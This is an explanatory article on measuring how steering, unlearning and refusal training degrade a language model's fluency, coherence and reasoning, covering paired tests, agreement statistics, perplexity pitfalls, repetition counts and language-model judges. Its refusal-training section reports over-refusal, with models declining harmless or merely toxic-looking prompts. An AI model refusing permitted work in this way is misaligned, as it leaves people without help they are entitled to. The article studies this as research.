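# Measuring what steering, unlearning and refusal training cost a language model in fluency, coherence and reasoning

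## Three interventions and three kinds of loss

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every candidate for the next token and choosing among them. Developers who want a trained model to behave differently usually modify it rather than train a new one. Steering pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction while it writes, unlearning removes chosen knowledge, and refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. All three can also damage abilities the developers didn't mean to change. The model may lose fluency and write faulty sentences, lose coherence and write paragraphs that don't make sense, or lose reasoning ability and fail at arithmetic it used to get right. The capability cost of an intervention is how much fluency, coherence or reasoning ability the model loses compared with the same model without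 the intervention.

Checking only whether the intervention worked would miss this loss. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" has in a sense forgotten everything it was meant to forget, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), but it is useless.

### Steering

Inside the model each token becomes a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it, so h is a running total of what the earlier layers have worked out. Engineers call this total the residual stream. Steering adds one more term at a chosen layer:

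h ← h + αv

The steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers with the same length as h, and the steering strength α is a single number that multiplies v. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

The vector usually comes from contrasting examples. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions in which one option showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other showed its opposite. They ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter at the end, took the difference between the hidden states at the two letters, and averaged these differences over all the questions. The two copies of a question differ only in that letter, so the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common. The average is v, which they added at every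 token after the user's prompt. They kept α small because larger values made the writing worse.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, hypothesize that the damage comes from steering in the residual stream. They suggest that the stream mixes the target trait with knowledge, truthfulness and a sense of place and time, so a vector taken from it picks up some of that unrelated material, and a large α amplifies it. They found some support for this when they steered only three attention heads (small components that feed into the stream) and got the persona they wanted with much less loss of coherence.

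Adding a steering vector αv to a state h changes both the direction of h and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) builds on this point. For example, suppose a state has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), so its length is 5. With v = (1, 0) and α = 5, the result is (8, 4), which has a length of about 8.9, and the cosine between the state and v (1 means the same direction) rises from 0.60 to 0.89. If another token's state points the same way as h but is shorter, (0.6, 0.8), the same addition gives (5.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.99. Whatever the second number represented now has almost no effect on the state's direction. The same α can therefore change some tokens' states slightly and largely overwrite others.

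One repair is to shrink the state back to its original length after each push. The method in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does this to keep the state close to those that occur in ordinary use. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments on seven models, however, letting the state grow somewhat longer while holding its direction fixed at a strong setting lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of up to 1.8. This happened even though the concepts they steered were encoded almost wholly in the state's direction: a classifier given only lengths did about as well as chance. They guess that a strongly steered state of the original length has too little room left for the rest of the context.

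### Unlearning

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Retraining from scratch usually costs too much, so developers adjust the existing weights instead. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses the direction of ordinary training steps on the forget set so that they lower the probability of its text instead of raising it.

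The method has no built-in stopping point because the reversed loss can fall without limit, whereas the ordinary training loss cannot fall below zero. Zhang and colleagues showed on a small classifier that the updates do not shrink even when the probability of the forgotten answer is close to zero, so the weights keep changing. In their language-model runs, usefulness on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish. Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization, shrinks the update from each example as the model forgets it, which greatly slows the collapse but does not rule it out.

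Forget sets also consist largely of ordinary language. If the target is the city where somebody was born, the sentence also contains "was", "born" and "in", and lowering the probability of the whole sentence lowers theirs too. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. They used TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of invented authors, where Negative Preference Optimization cut the score for remaining usefulness from 0.76 to 0.11. Targeting only the unwanted words helped, but usefulness still fell by 74 percent, so the ordinary words explain at most part of the loss.

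Unlearning also damages related knowledge. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved for linear regression that the extra error on a retained example grows with the square of its overlap with the forgotten one, and they saw the same pattern in image classifiers. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found something similar in language models. After gradient ascent on Wikipedia passages, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on passages about unrelated topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these three groups of passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. Two gentler methods did far less damage, but it was still greatest on the forgotten passages and smallest on unrelated topics.

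### Refusal training

Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal but doesn't mark which words made the request harmful. A model that learns to refuse "How do I break into a house at night?" may therefore associate refusal partly with "How do I" and "a house at night". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such harmless phrases "refusal triggers" and reports that, measured on hidden states, the harmless queries that models rejected were closer to the triggers than the ones they accepted.

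Refusal training can make a model decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. In the experiments of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), it raised the share of toxic prompts that two models of seven and eight billion parameters withstood to more than 90 percent, but the models also refused more than 20 percent of prompts that only looked toxic. For a time, a smaller model refused even normal prompts with a probability of about 10 percent. The wording of the training answers also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on answers that gave only the reason for declining, without stating a refusal, complied with many more harmless prompts that looked alarming and still complied with few harmful ones.

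Refusal training can reduce a model's abilities as well as its willingness to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports on models trained to refuse both unsafe requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general capability and correct answers. The opposite order preserved both, which suggests that the loss depends a good deal on how the training is done. Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, can also lose accuracy after refusal training, which researchers call the safety tax.

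### Fluency, coherence and reasoning

Fluency is whether each sentence reads as natural, grammatical language. Coherence is whether the sentences of a text connect in topic, reference and logic. Reasoning is drawing the right conclusion from the given facts, and evaluators mostly measure it by the share of tasks a model gets right.

A text can be fluent, coherent or correctly reasoned without being all three. "The court fined the firm. Penguins nest in colonies. My bicycle needs a chain" is fluent but incoherent. "Court fine firm. Firm appeal. Judge cancel fine" is easy enough to follow but not fluent. "The fine was 200 euros a day for 12 days, so the firm owed 2,600 euros" is fluent and coherent, but the total is wrong. A reply of "B" to a multiple-choice question can be correct, but it contains no prose to judge for fluency or coherence.

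That last case matters in practice because researchers often check for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Izawa and colleagues steered models towards six personas and found that for five of them MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5 percent, even at strengths where the models' prose had already badly deteriorated. Human raters and language-model judges also need to keep the qualities separate. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), the judge is told to score fluency from 0 to 2 regardless of whether the response addresses the prompt, and not to deduct points for text that a length limit cut off mid-sentence.

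Four short answers to the question "What happened in the case?" make useful test pieces for any measure. Suppose that answer A is accurate.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| A (coherent) | The court fined the firm. The firm appealed the ruling. The ruling was overturned. |
| B (loop) | The firm appealed the ruling. The firm appealed the ruling. The firm appealed the ruling. |
| C (refusal) | I can't help with that request. |
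| D (contradiction) | The court fined the firm. The firm appealed the ruling. So the firm never appealed. |

Every sentence in the table is grammatical, so checking one sentence at a time finds no fault in any of the four. B stays on topic and never contradicts itself, but it makes no progress. C is useless as an answer if the question is harmless. D is the hardest to catch because it begins with the same ten words as A and keeps to the same court and firm. Only a reader who connects its last sentence with the one before it will see the problem.

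### The paired comparison

To measure a cost, an evaluator gives the same prompts to the changed and the unchanged model, scores both sets of answers, and subtracts prompt by prompt. With n prompts x₁ to xₙ and a score s on which higher is better:

capability cost = (1/n) Σ [s(unchanged model, xᵢ) − s(changed model, xᵢ)]

A positive result means a loss. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses school exams to explain why pairing helps. If one student scores 50 percent this year and another scored 60 percent last year, last year's exam may simply have been easier. The same ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a difference between the students if they took the same exam. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to tell them apart. Pairing and averaging over several answers per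 problem together reduce that to between 2 and 4 points.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, sort the prompts into a two-by-two table by whether the unchanged and changed models answer them correctly. Prompts that both models get right or both get wrong carry no information about which model is better. The comparison therefore depends on b, the number of prompts only the unchanged model gets right, and c, the number only the changed model gets right. If the change did no harm, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and the McNemar test gives the probability of a b at least as large as the one observed. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the changed model loses 60 and gains 40. The drop is 2 points, and chance would produce one at least that large about 3 times in 100. If it loses 260 and gains 240,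 the drop is still 2 points, but chance would produce one at least that large about 20 times in 100. Kübler and colleagues worked with compressed models, but the same arithmetic applies to any before-and-after comparison. They calculate that in typical conditions (half the answers right, a tenth of them flipping), ignoring the fact that both models answered the same prompts overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

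Measuring the loss from an intervention requires running the unchanged model under identical conditions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) included a control run through the same software with the steering strength α set to 0. The steered model always took its most probable next token, which removes the randomness of sampling, but a control is still useful because rounding errors alone can make one model give different answers on different hardware.

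The choice of prompts determines what counts as a loss. Unlearning is meant to make the model fail on the forget set, and refusal training is meant to make it refuse harmful requests, so neither result should count as a loss. That still leaves a great deal to measure. For unlearning, it includes every fact unconnected with the target, as Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. Any practical set of prompts covers only a sample of what remains.

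Averages can also hide changes, because gains on some datasets cancel losses on others. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by squaring the difference between steered and unsteered scores on each dataset before averaging. By that measure, reasoning changed by less than 2 percent under steering, while social behaviours such as flattery and moral and political judgment changed by more than 10 percent in one model. The reasoning tests were multiple-choice, so, like MMLU, they don't detect broken prose.

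### Measuring agreement

Researchers check a measure by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts. Pearson's correlation, r, captures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order matters. If people rate four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a measure gives them 1, 2, 3 and 100, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.79. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) repeats a warning that one very bad system can also inflate Pearson's correlation. A model steered until it produces gibberish is such a system.

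Neither correlation notices a constant offset. A judge that always scores one point below the human rater has a correlation of 1 and never once gives the same score. Cohen's weighted kappa does register this:

κ = 1 − (average observed gap) / (average gap expected by chance)

Linearly weighted kappa compares the average gap between two raters' scores with the gap expected by chance, counting a two-point gap twice as much as a one-point gap. The chance gap is the average that would result if both raters used each score as often as they do now but assigned the scores to texts at random. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared their own fluency ratings, from 0 to 2, with those of a language-model judge. The scores matched on 1,004 texts, differed by one point on 169 and differed by two on 15. Exact agreement was 85 percent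 and the average gap was 0.17, but kappa was only 0.620 because the gap expected by chance was already small, at about 0.44.

Kappa can be near zero even when two raters almost always agree. If a person and a judge each call 98 of 100 texts fluent but reject a different two, they agree on 96 texts and kappa is slightly below zero. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) notes a real case of near-perfect agreement with a kappa of about 0. A low kappa on a set of almost uniformly good texts is therefore weak evidence about the judge.

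The largest differences between published figures for agreement between judge and human ratings often come from averaging. Suppose a judge and a person both rate texts written at several steering strengths, and each score is the typical quality at that strength plus independent noise. If typical quality has a variance of 1 across strengths and the noise in each score has a variance of 4, the correlation over single texts is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. Averaging 100 texts at each strength before correlating reduces the noise variance to 4/100 and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.04), or 0.96, though neither rater has become better.

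Real data show much the same pattern. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, studied ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Question-answering systems' average scores correlated well with human judgment, but over the individual answers of one system the correlation was 0.31, and many correct answers scored badly because their wording differed from the reference. A correlation over averages is good evidence that a measure can rank steering strengths or training methods, but not that it can identify individual bad answers.

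The choice of human raters can matter as much as the averaging. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a single language-model judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with existing ratings from two groups of people. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' averaged ratings were reliable, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the difference, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did.

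## Perplexity and counts of repetition

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text from left to right and gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. For a text of L tokens, x₁ to x_L,

perplexity = exp[−(1/L) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

The part inside the square brackets is the average negative log probability per token, or log-perplexity, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gives every token in the text a probability of 0.1 has a log-perplexity of 2.30 nats and a perplexity of 10, the same as a model that assigns equal probability to ten possible tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model reaches only if it assigns probability 1 to every token in the text.

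*Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pools a collection of texts by adding up their negative log probabilities and dividing by the total number of tokens, instead of averaging the texts' separate perplexities. If a 10-token text has a perplexity of 100 and a 990-token text has a perplexity of 10, the plain average is 55, but the pooled perplexity is 10.2. Two perplexities are comparable only if they come from the same texts, divided into tokens in the same way and scored with the same amount of preceding context. A steered, unlearned or refusal-trained model normally keeps the original model's tokenizer, so the texts are divided into the same tokens before and after the change.

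### Held-out and generative perplexity

Researchers use the word "perplexity" for two measures that answer different questions.

| | Held-out perplexity | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Fixed text written by people | Text written by the changed model |
| Scoring model | The changed model | A separate, fixed model |
| Meaning of a low score | The changed model predicts human text well | The fixed model predicts the changed model's text well |

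An evaluator measures held-out perplexity by running the changed model on existing text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. To measure generative perplexity, the evaluator has the changed model generate text, then computes the perplexity of that text under another model, often GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Most recent work on generative perplexity concerns diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it token by token. Researchers usually cannot calculate held-out perplexity exactly for these models, so they rely on generative perplexity. For example, *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for its main comparison, alongside a measure of word variety. Evaluators of ordinary token-by-token models can calculate both kinds of perplexity.

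### Why a collapsed model can score best

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, trace the difference between the two measures to a single term. Let P be the distribution of human text, G the distribution of texts that a model writes, and R the scoring model. For any text x,

−log R(x) = −log G(x) + log[G(x)/R(x)]

Averaging both sides over texts generated by G gives the generative line below, and averaging them over texts from P gives the held-out line.

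held-out: average of −log R(x) over human text = H(P) + KL(P‖R)

generative: average of −log R(x) over the model's own text = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

Dividing each line by the number of tokens and exponentiating gives a perplexity. The entropy H measures how unpredictable a source's texts are, and it is 0 if the source always produces the same text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is 0 when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

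In the held-out line, R is the model under test. H(P) is the same for every model scored on the same human text, so the score falls only if the model moves closer to human text. In the generative line, G is the model under test, so H(G) changes from model to model. The score falls if G moves closer to the scorer, but also if G writes less varied text.

For example, suppose only four texts are possible and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A model that writes the four texts in those proportions has a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 1.33 nats, for a total of 1.33. A model that writes only the first text has a divergence of 0.92 and an entropy of 0, for a total of 0.92. The second model gets the better, lower score, even though the first matches the scorer's probabilities perfectly. No model can score better than one that always writes the scorer's most probable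 text.

Refusal training can push a model in this direction. If the model answers every prompt with the same stock sentence, H(G) is 0 and its generative perplexity depends only on the probability the scorer assigns to that sentence.

Franca and Tong wanted to see how far real scorers can be misled, so they built four text generators that need no training. They scored the output with GPT-2 Large and calculated the word entropy of each text, −Σ p(w) log p(w), where p(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are w. Researchers report word entropy alongside generative perplexity to catch repetitive writing. The table gives results for texts of 1,024 tokens modelled on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with three trained diffusion models for comparison.

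| Source | How it produces text | Generative perplexity | Word entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Written by people | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Periodic-400 | Lists the 400 most common tokens in order, then starts again | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Mirror | Draws 512 common tokens at random, then copies them | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank | Strings together common five-token phrases at random | 60.7 | 4.63 |
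| Top-64 | Draws from the 64 most common tokens at random | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| CoBit-M | Trained model | 19.3 | 5.39 |
| Plaid | Trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| MDLM | Trained model | 110.5 | 5.64 |

Periodic-400 always outputs the same text, which begins ", the. to of and a in". It still has a better perplexity than Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and its word entropy is higher than that of human text. Shorter lists, which repeat more often within 1,024 tokens, have better perplexities than human text, though Periodic-400 does not. Several of them had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14 with word entropies in the range of the trained models. High perplexities are no more reliable than low ones, since MDLM writes recognizable English sentences but had a worse perplexity than random draws from 64 tokens.

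The problem also seems to occur in generators that weren't built to exploit it, such as CoBit-M. CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity of the twelve trained models, and its texts overlapped heavily with one another. The sample that Franca and Tong print contains the same long string of political headlines twice. When nine people compared short extracts from the twelve models and from human text, CoBit-M came tenth of the thirteen sources, although 300 comparisons are too few to settle the exact order.

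Jiang and colleagues took real passages and damaged them in controlled ways. The undamaged texts had a generative perplexity of 15.14. One well-chosen passage copied 512 times scored 6.43, and its word entropy was above average. Texts that restarted from the beginning at the halfway point scored 4.63, while their word entropy fell by only 3 percent. The drop was small because the entropy formula uses only each word's share of the text, and writing a text out twice leaves those shares unchanged. Texts made from unrelated passages scored 11.51 when the passages came from the most predictable 5 percent of the collection. One of these texts jumped from Android programming to professional football.

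Incoherence does raise perplexity somewhat. In another test by Jiang and colleagues, texts stitched together from random sources had a perplexity of 22.16, nearly 50% higher than real text. But when they mixed 307 of these texts with 205 repetitive ones, the set's perplexity was 11.32 and its average word entropy was 5.437, almost identical to the real texts' 5.443. The effects of the two kinds of damage had cancelled out in word entropy, which was meant to detect them.

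Small differences in variety affect generative perplexity even when the text has not collapsed. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generative Frontiers* that if the divergence stays the same, lowering the entropy by δ nats per token divides generative perplexity by e^δ, so a drop of 0.3 nats lowers the score by 26 percent. They could reverse the ranking of three diffusion models by adjusting the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, while keeping every model's word entropy at a reasonable level.

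The same effect may explain why GPT-2 small, a weak model by current standards, had a lower generative perplexity (12.09) than human text (16.9) in the tests by He and colleagues. The word entropy of GPT-2 small's text was 0.29 nats lower than that of human text. If the entropy of its whole texts was lower by the same amount per token, that alone would account for a factor of 1.33 in the 1.40 ratio between the two perplexities.

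Pynadath and colleagues recommend running each model at several temperatures and comparing perplexities at equal word entropy. An evaluator could compare a changed and an unchanged model this way. The method assumes that word entropy ranks models in the same order as the entropy of their whole texts. Periodic-400 violates that assumption, with a word entropy of 5.93 and a true entropy of 0, so the evaluator still needs to check whether a model's answers repeat one another.

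Perplexity also depends on which model does the scoring. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2 Large to score text from four sizes of GPT-2. GPT-2 Large itself had the lowest perplexity, 7.5, ahead of the more capable GPT-2 XL with 8.5. This is a reason not to score a steered model's text with the unsteered model, because the divergence term would then count every difference between the two, including the intended change of style or topic.

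### Loops

Gradient ascent can leave a model repeating itself, as *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) illustrates with sample outputs. Suppose a damaged model writes an eight-token sentence four times in a row. The scorer gives each token of the first copy a probability of 0.1 and each of the 24 repeated tokens a probability of 0.95. Then

log-perplexity = (8 × 2.303 + 24 × 0.051) / 32 = 0.614

and the perplexity is about 1.85. If the model had instead written 32 tokens of ordinary prose, each with a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would have been 10. With every further copy the score of the loop gets closer to 1/0.95, or 1.05.

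A probability of 0.95 is realistic for a loop. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), the probability of a repeated word rose with almost every added copy. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeated "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and found that the probabilities of its tokens quickly levelled off near 1.

Models probably learn to expect repetition from ordinary writing. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. An article about a cemetery keeps using the word "cemetery", so a model that raises the probability of words it has already seen predicts real text better. A loop repeats words to a degree that human writing almost never does. Using a stronger scorer doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Unifying Interpretability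 and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to score text from models with altered internal states, and the results still didn't track coherence.

### Confident mistakes

Held-out perplexity has no entropy term to exploit, but it has the weakness of combining how often a model is right with how confident it is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies this by having a model copy a string of zeros and ones, a task with only one right answer. Perplexity here measures the probability the model gives to the correct digits.

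They prove that if a model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, always giving the right digit a probability of at least 1 − γ, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with a log-perplexity barely above −log(1 − γ). If the model copies the first string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of its failures approaches 0, the score of a perfect copy.

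The proof changes one digit of the long string. Earlier work had shown that this kind of model gives nearly the same output probabilities for two long inputs if they differ in a small enough share of their digits and end in the same symbol. The model therefore copies the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. It can give the correct digit a very low probability, but log-perplexity averages the penalty over the whole string. If the model gives one digit in 1,000 a probability of one in a million and predicts the others with certainty, the log-perplexity is 13.8/1,000, or 0.014, and the perplexity is 1.01.

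The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models, if their method of encoding word positions meets a technical condition, as the common methods do. It also assumes that the model always chooses its most probable next token and that its probabilities are never exactly zero. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small model trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary text.

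The trouble with confidence doesn't depend on long texts. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c. Its log-perplexity is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.378 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.551 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.423 |

The model with 92 percent accuracy looks worse than the one with 90 percent because each of its mistakes adds 4.6 nats of loss instead of 2.3. At a confidence of 0.99, it would need about 93.1 percent accuracy to match the other model. Underconfidence can also mislead. The model with 90 percent accuracy and a confidence of only 0.60 looks worse than one with 85 percent accuracy.

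An intervention could change perplexity in this way without changing any answers. If accuracy stays at 0.90 and confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.99, perplexity rises from 1.38 to 1.60.

To see how often perplexity and accuracy disagree in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a model to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, the copies' log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. Perplexity was a good guide to accuracy only on the lengths used in training, so it may also be unreliable for testing a strongly steered model, whose internal states may be unlike any that occurred in training.

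### From low perplexity to fluency

A common argument is that text with low generative perplexity is fluent. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), for instance, notes that lower scores are associated with higher perceived fluency, but adds that repetition can also produce low scores. The argument depends on four premises.

1. The scorer gives fluent text a high probability. This is roughly true of text that resembles the scorer's training data. It is less safe for a model steered towards an unusual style, which may write well in a way the scorer has rarely encountered.
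2. Text with a high probability is fluent. This is a separate claim, and it is false. A loop has a very high probability, and so do the later rounds of a Periodic list.
3. Averaging over tokens doesn't hide faults. In a long text it does. If 990 tokens have an average log-perplexity of 2.30 and a garbled sentence of 10 tokens has 8, the perplexity of the whole text rises only from 10 to 10.6.
4. Nothing else about the texts affects the score. In fact Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have higher perplexities than long ones and that punctuation can change the score considerably. A six-word refusal may therefore look less fluent than a page of dull prose.

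The conclusion is often still right. Among their twelve trained models, Franca and Tong found a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between generative perplexity and the preferences of a language-model judge. Adding the four untrained generators reduced it to 0.46. The judge's correlation with human preferences was 0.67, so the 0.90 doesn't show equally close agreement with people. Generative perplexity seems to be a fair guide when every model in the comparison writes more or less normal text, but an evaluator can't assume this when looking for the point at which steering or unlearning breaks a model.

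Held-out perplexity is on firmer ground when the question is whether an intervention has damaged a model's ability to predict human text. Because H(P) is the same before and after, it cancels:

log(perplexity after / perplexity before) = (1/L) [KL(P‖changed model) − KL(P‖unchanged model)]

The ratio of the two perplexities therefore shows how much further the model has moved from human text. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, calculate this ratio separately for text the model should forget, text from the same field that it should still know, and Wikipedia. They used the unlearning method RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose roughly 10,000-fold on the hazardous text, as intended, but also roughly 100-fold on the related text. On Wikipedia the ratio was 1.0. With another method, Obliviate,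 the ratio was only 1.1 on the hazardous text but 1.7 on Wikipedia, so the model had lost more general ability than hazardous knowledge.

A ratio near 1 on the text to be kept shows that the model still predicts that text about as well as before. Ataee and Triantafillou treat this as a sign that the model is still fluent, but the test differs from ordinary use. At every step of the test the model predicts from correct, human-written text, whereas in use it has to continue from its own words, and one odd choice can lead to a loop. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still writes well, though a ratio well above 1 on ordinary text is good evidence of damage.

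### Type-token ratio and n-gram entropy

Since perplexity can improve when a model repeats itself, evaluators also count repetition. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) describes the relationship between types and tokens as the most common basis for measuring vocabulary richness.

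Single words say nothing about repeated phrases, so some researchers count n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. A bigram has two words and a trigram three. If f(k) is the share of a text's n-grams that are k, then

n-gram entropy = −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

The result is in bits. It is 0 if every n-gram in the text is the same, and reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of n-grams, if no n-gram occurs twice. Here are both measures for the four test answers about the court case, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

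| Answer | Words | Type-token ratio | Bigram entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coherent) | 14 | 0.57 | 3.39 |
| B (loop) | 15 | 0.27 | 2.31 |
| C (refusal) | 6 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| D (contradiction) | 15 | 0.53 | 3.47 |

Both measures separate the loop from the coherent answer, as intended. The refusal has the highest possible type-token ratio because it is too short to repeat a word. Its bigram entropy is almost identical to the loop's, also because it is short, since five bigrams can give at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The contradictory answer has slightly higher bigram entropy than the accurate one.

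Length affects the two measures in opposite directions. In a long text of L words, the number of different words grows roughly as αL^β, with β below 1. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) derives from this that the type-token ratio falls as αL^(β−1) and confirms it on very large collections of text. If β were 0.7, a text ten times as long would have half the ratio. An intervention that merely shortens a model's answers will therefore appear to enrich its vocabulary. *What do complexity measures measure?* (2022) corrects for length by calculating the ratio on random samples of a fixed length and averaging the results. Cutting the changed and unchanged models' answers to the same length has much the same effect.

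Research on unlearning and on knowledge editing (changing single facts in a trained model) often reports n-gram entropy as "fluency", but the maximum possible entropy rises with the length of the answer, so shorter answers tend to get lower scores. The formula also varies. The benchmark RWKU, which tests the unlearning of real-world knowledge, averages the bigram and trigram entropies of a model's answers to general instructions, according to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026). *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) adds the two with weights of 2/3 and 4/3. Those weights sum to 2, so the total is twice the corresponding weighted average. Readers therefore can't compare "fluency" figures across papers without checking the formula.

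Answer length probably affected the fluency scores in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to forget certain topics, using several reward schemes. The median RWKU fluency score was 6.17 when the scheme rewarded refusals and 7.05 when it discouraged them. They suggest that such differences come from shorter or more cautious answers. This is plausible, since cutting a text with no repeated n-grams to 54 percent of its length lowers its score by 0.88 bits. The lower score may therefore reflect brief but grammatical refusals.

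Even at a fixed length, n-gram entropy measures variety, not fluency. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph leaves its type-token ratio unchanged and usually raises its bigram entropy, because it breaks up common phrases such as "of the". *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts repeated sequences of one to four words as a sign that an edited model has broken down. One output that ran "Dutch Dutch language Dutch language" had a count of 183. A count that high is good evidence of a loop, but a low count is little evidence that the sentences are grammatical.

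Perplexity and repetition counts fail on different texts, so it makes sense to use them together. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares the share of a text's bigrams that are distinct and divides it by the log-perplexity. In the loop of four eight-token sentences, at most 8 of the 31 bigrams are distinct, so the score is at most 0.258²/0.614, or 0.11. For 32 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 10 and no repeated bigrams, it is 1/2.303, or 0.43. The combined score correctly ranks the prose above the loop, whereas perplexity alone ranked the loop higher. It does not detect the fault in answer D, whose words are varied and whose sentences are all easy to predict.

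## Coherence scores from a language-model judge

Human readers can find the fault in answer D, but they are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead use a second language model, called a coherence judge. They paste each answer into a fixed prompt, and the judge returns a number.

### How a judge produces a score

The judge's prompt normally contains the question, the answer, a scale, and anchors (short descriptions of what particular scores mean). *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studies steering how models play strategic games, includes a widely copied version with a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 0 is for text that isn't valid English, 50 is for a rambling answer that "kind of makes sense", and 100 is for an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. The judge must reply with only the number.

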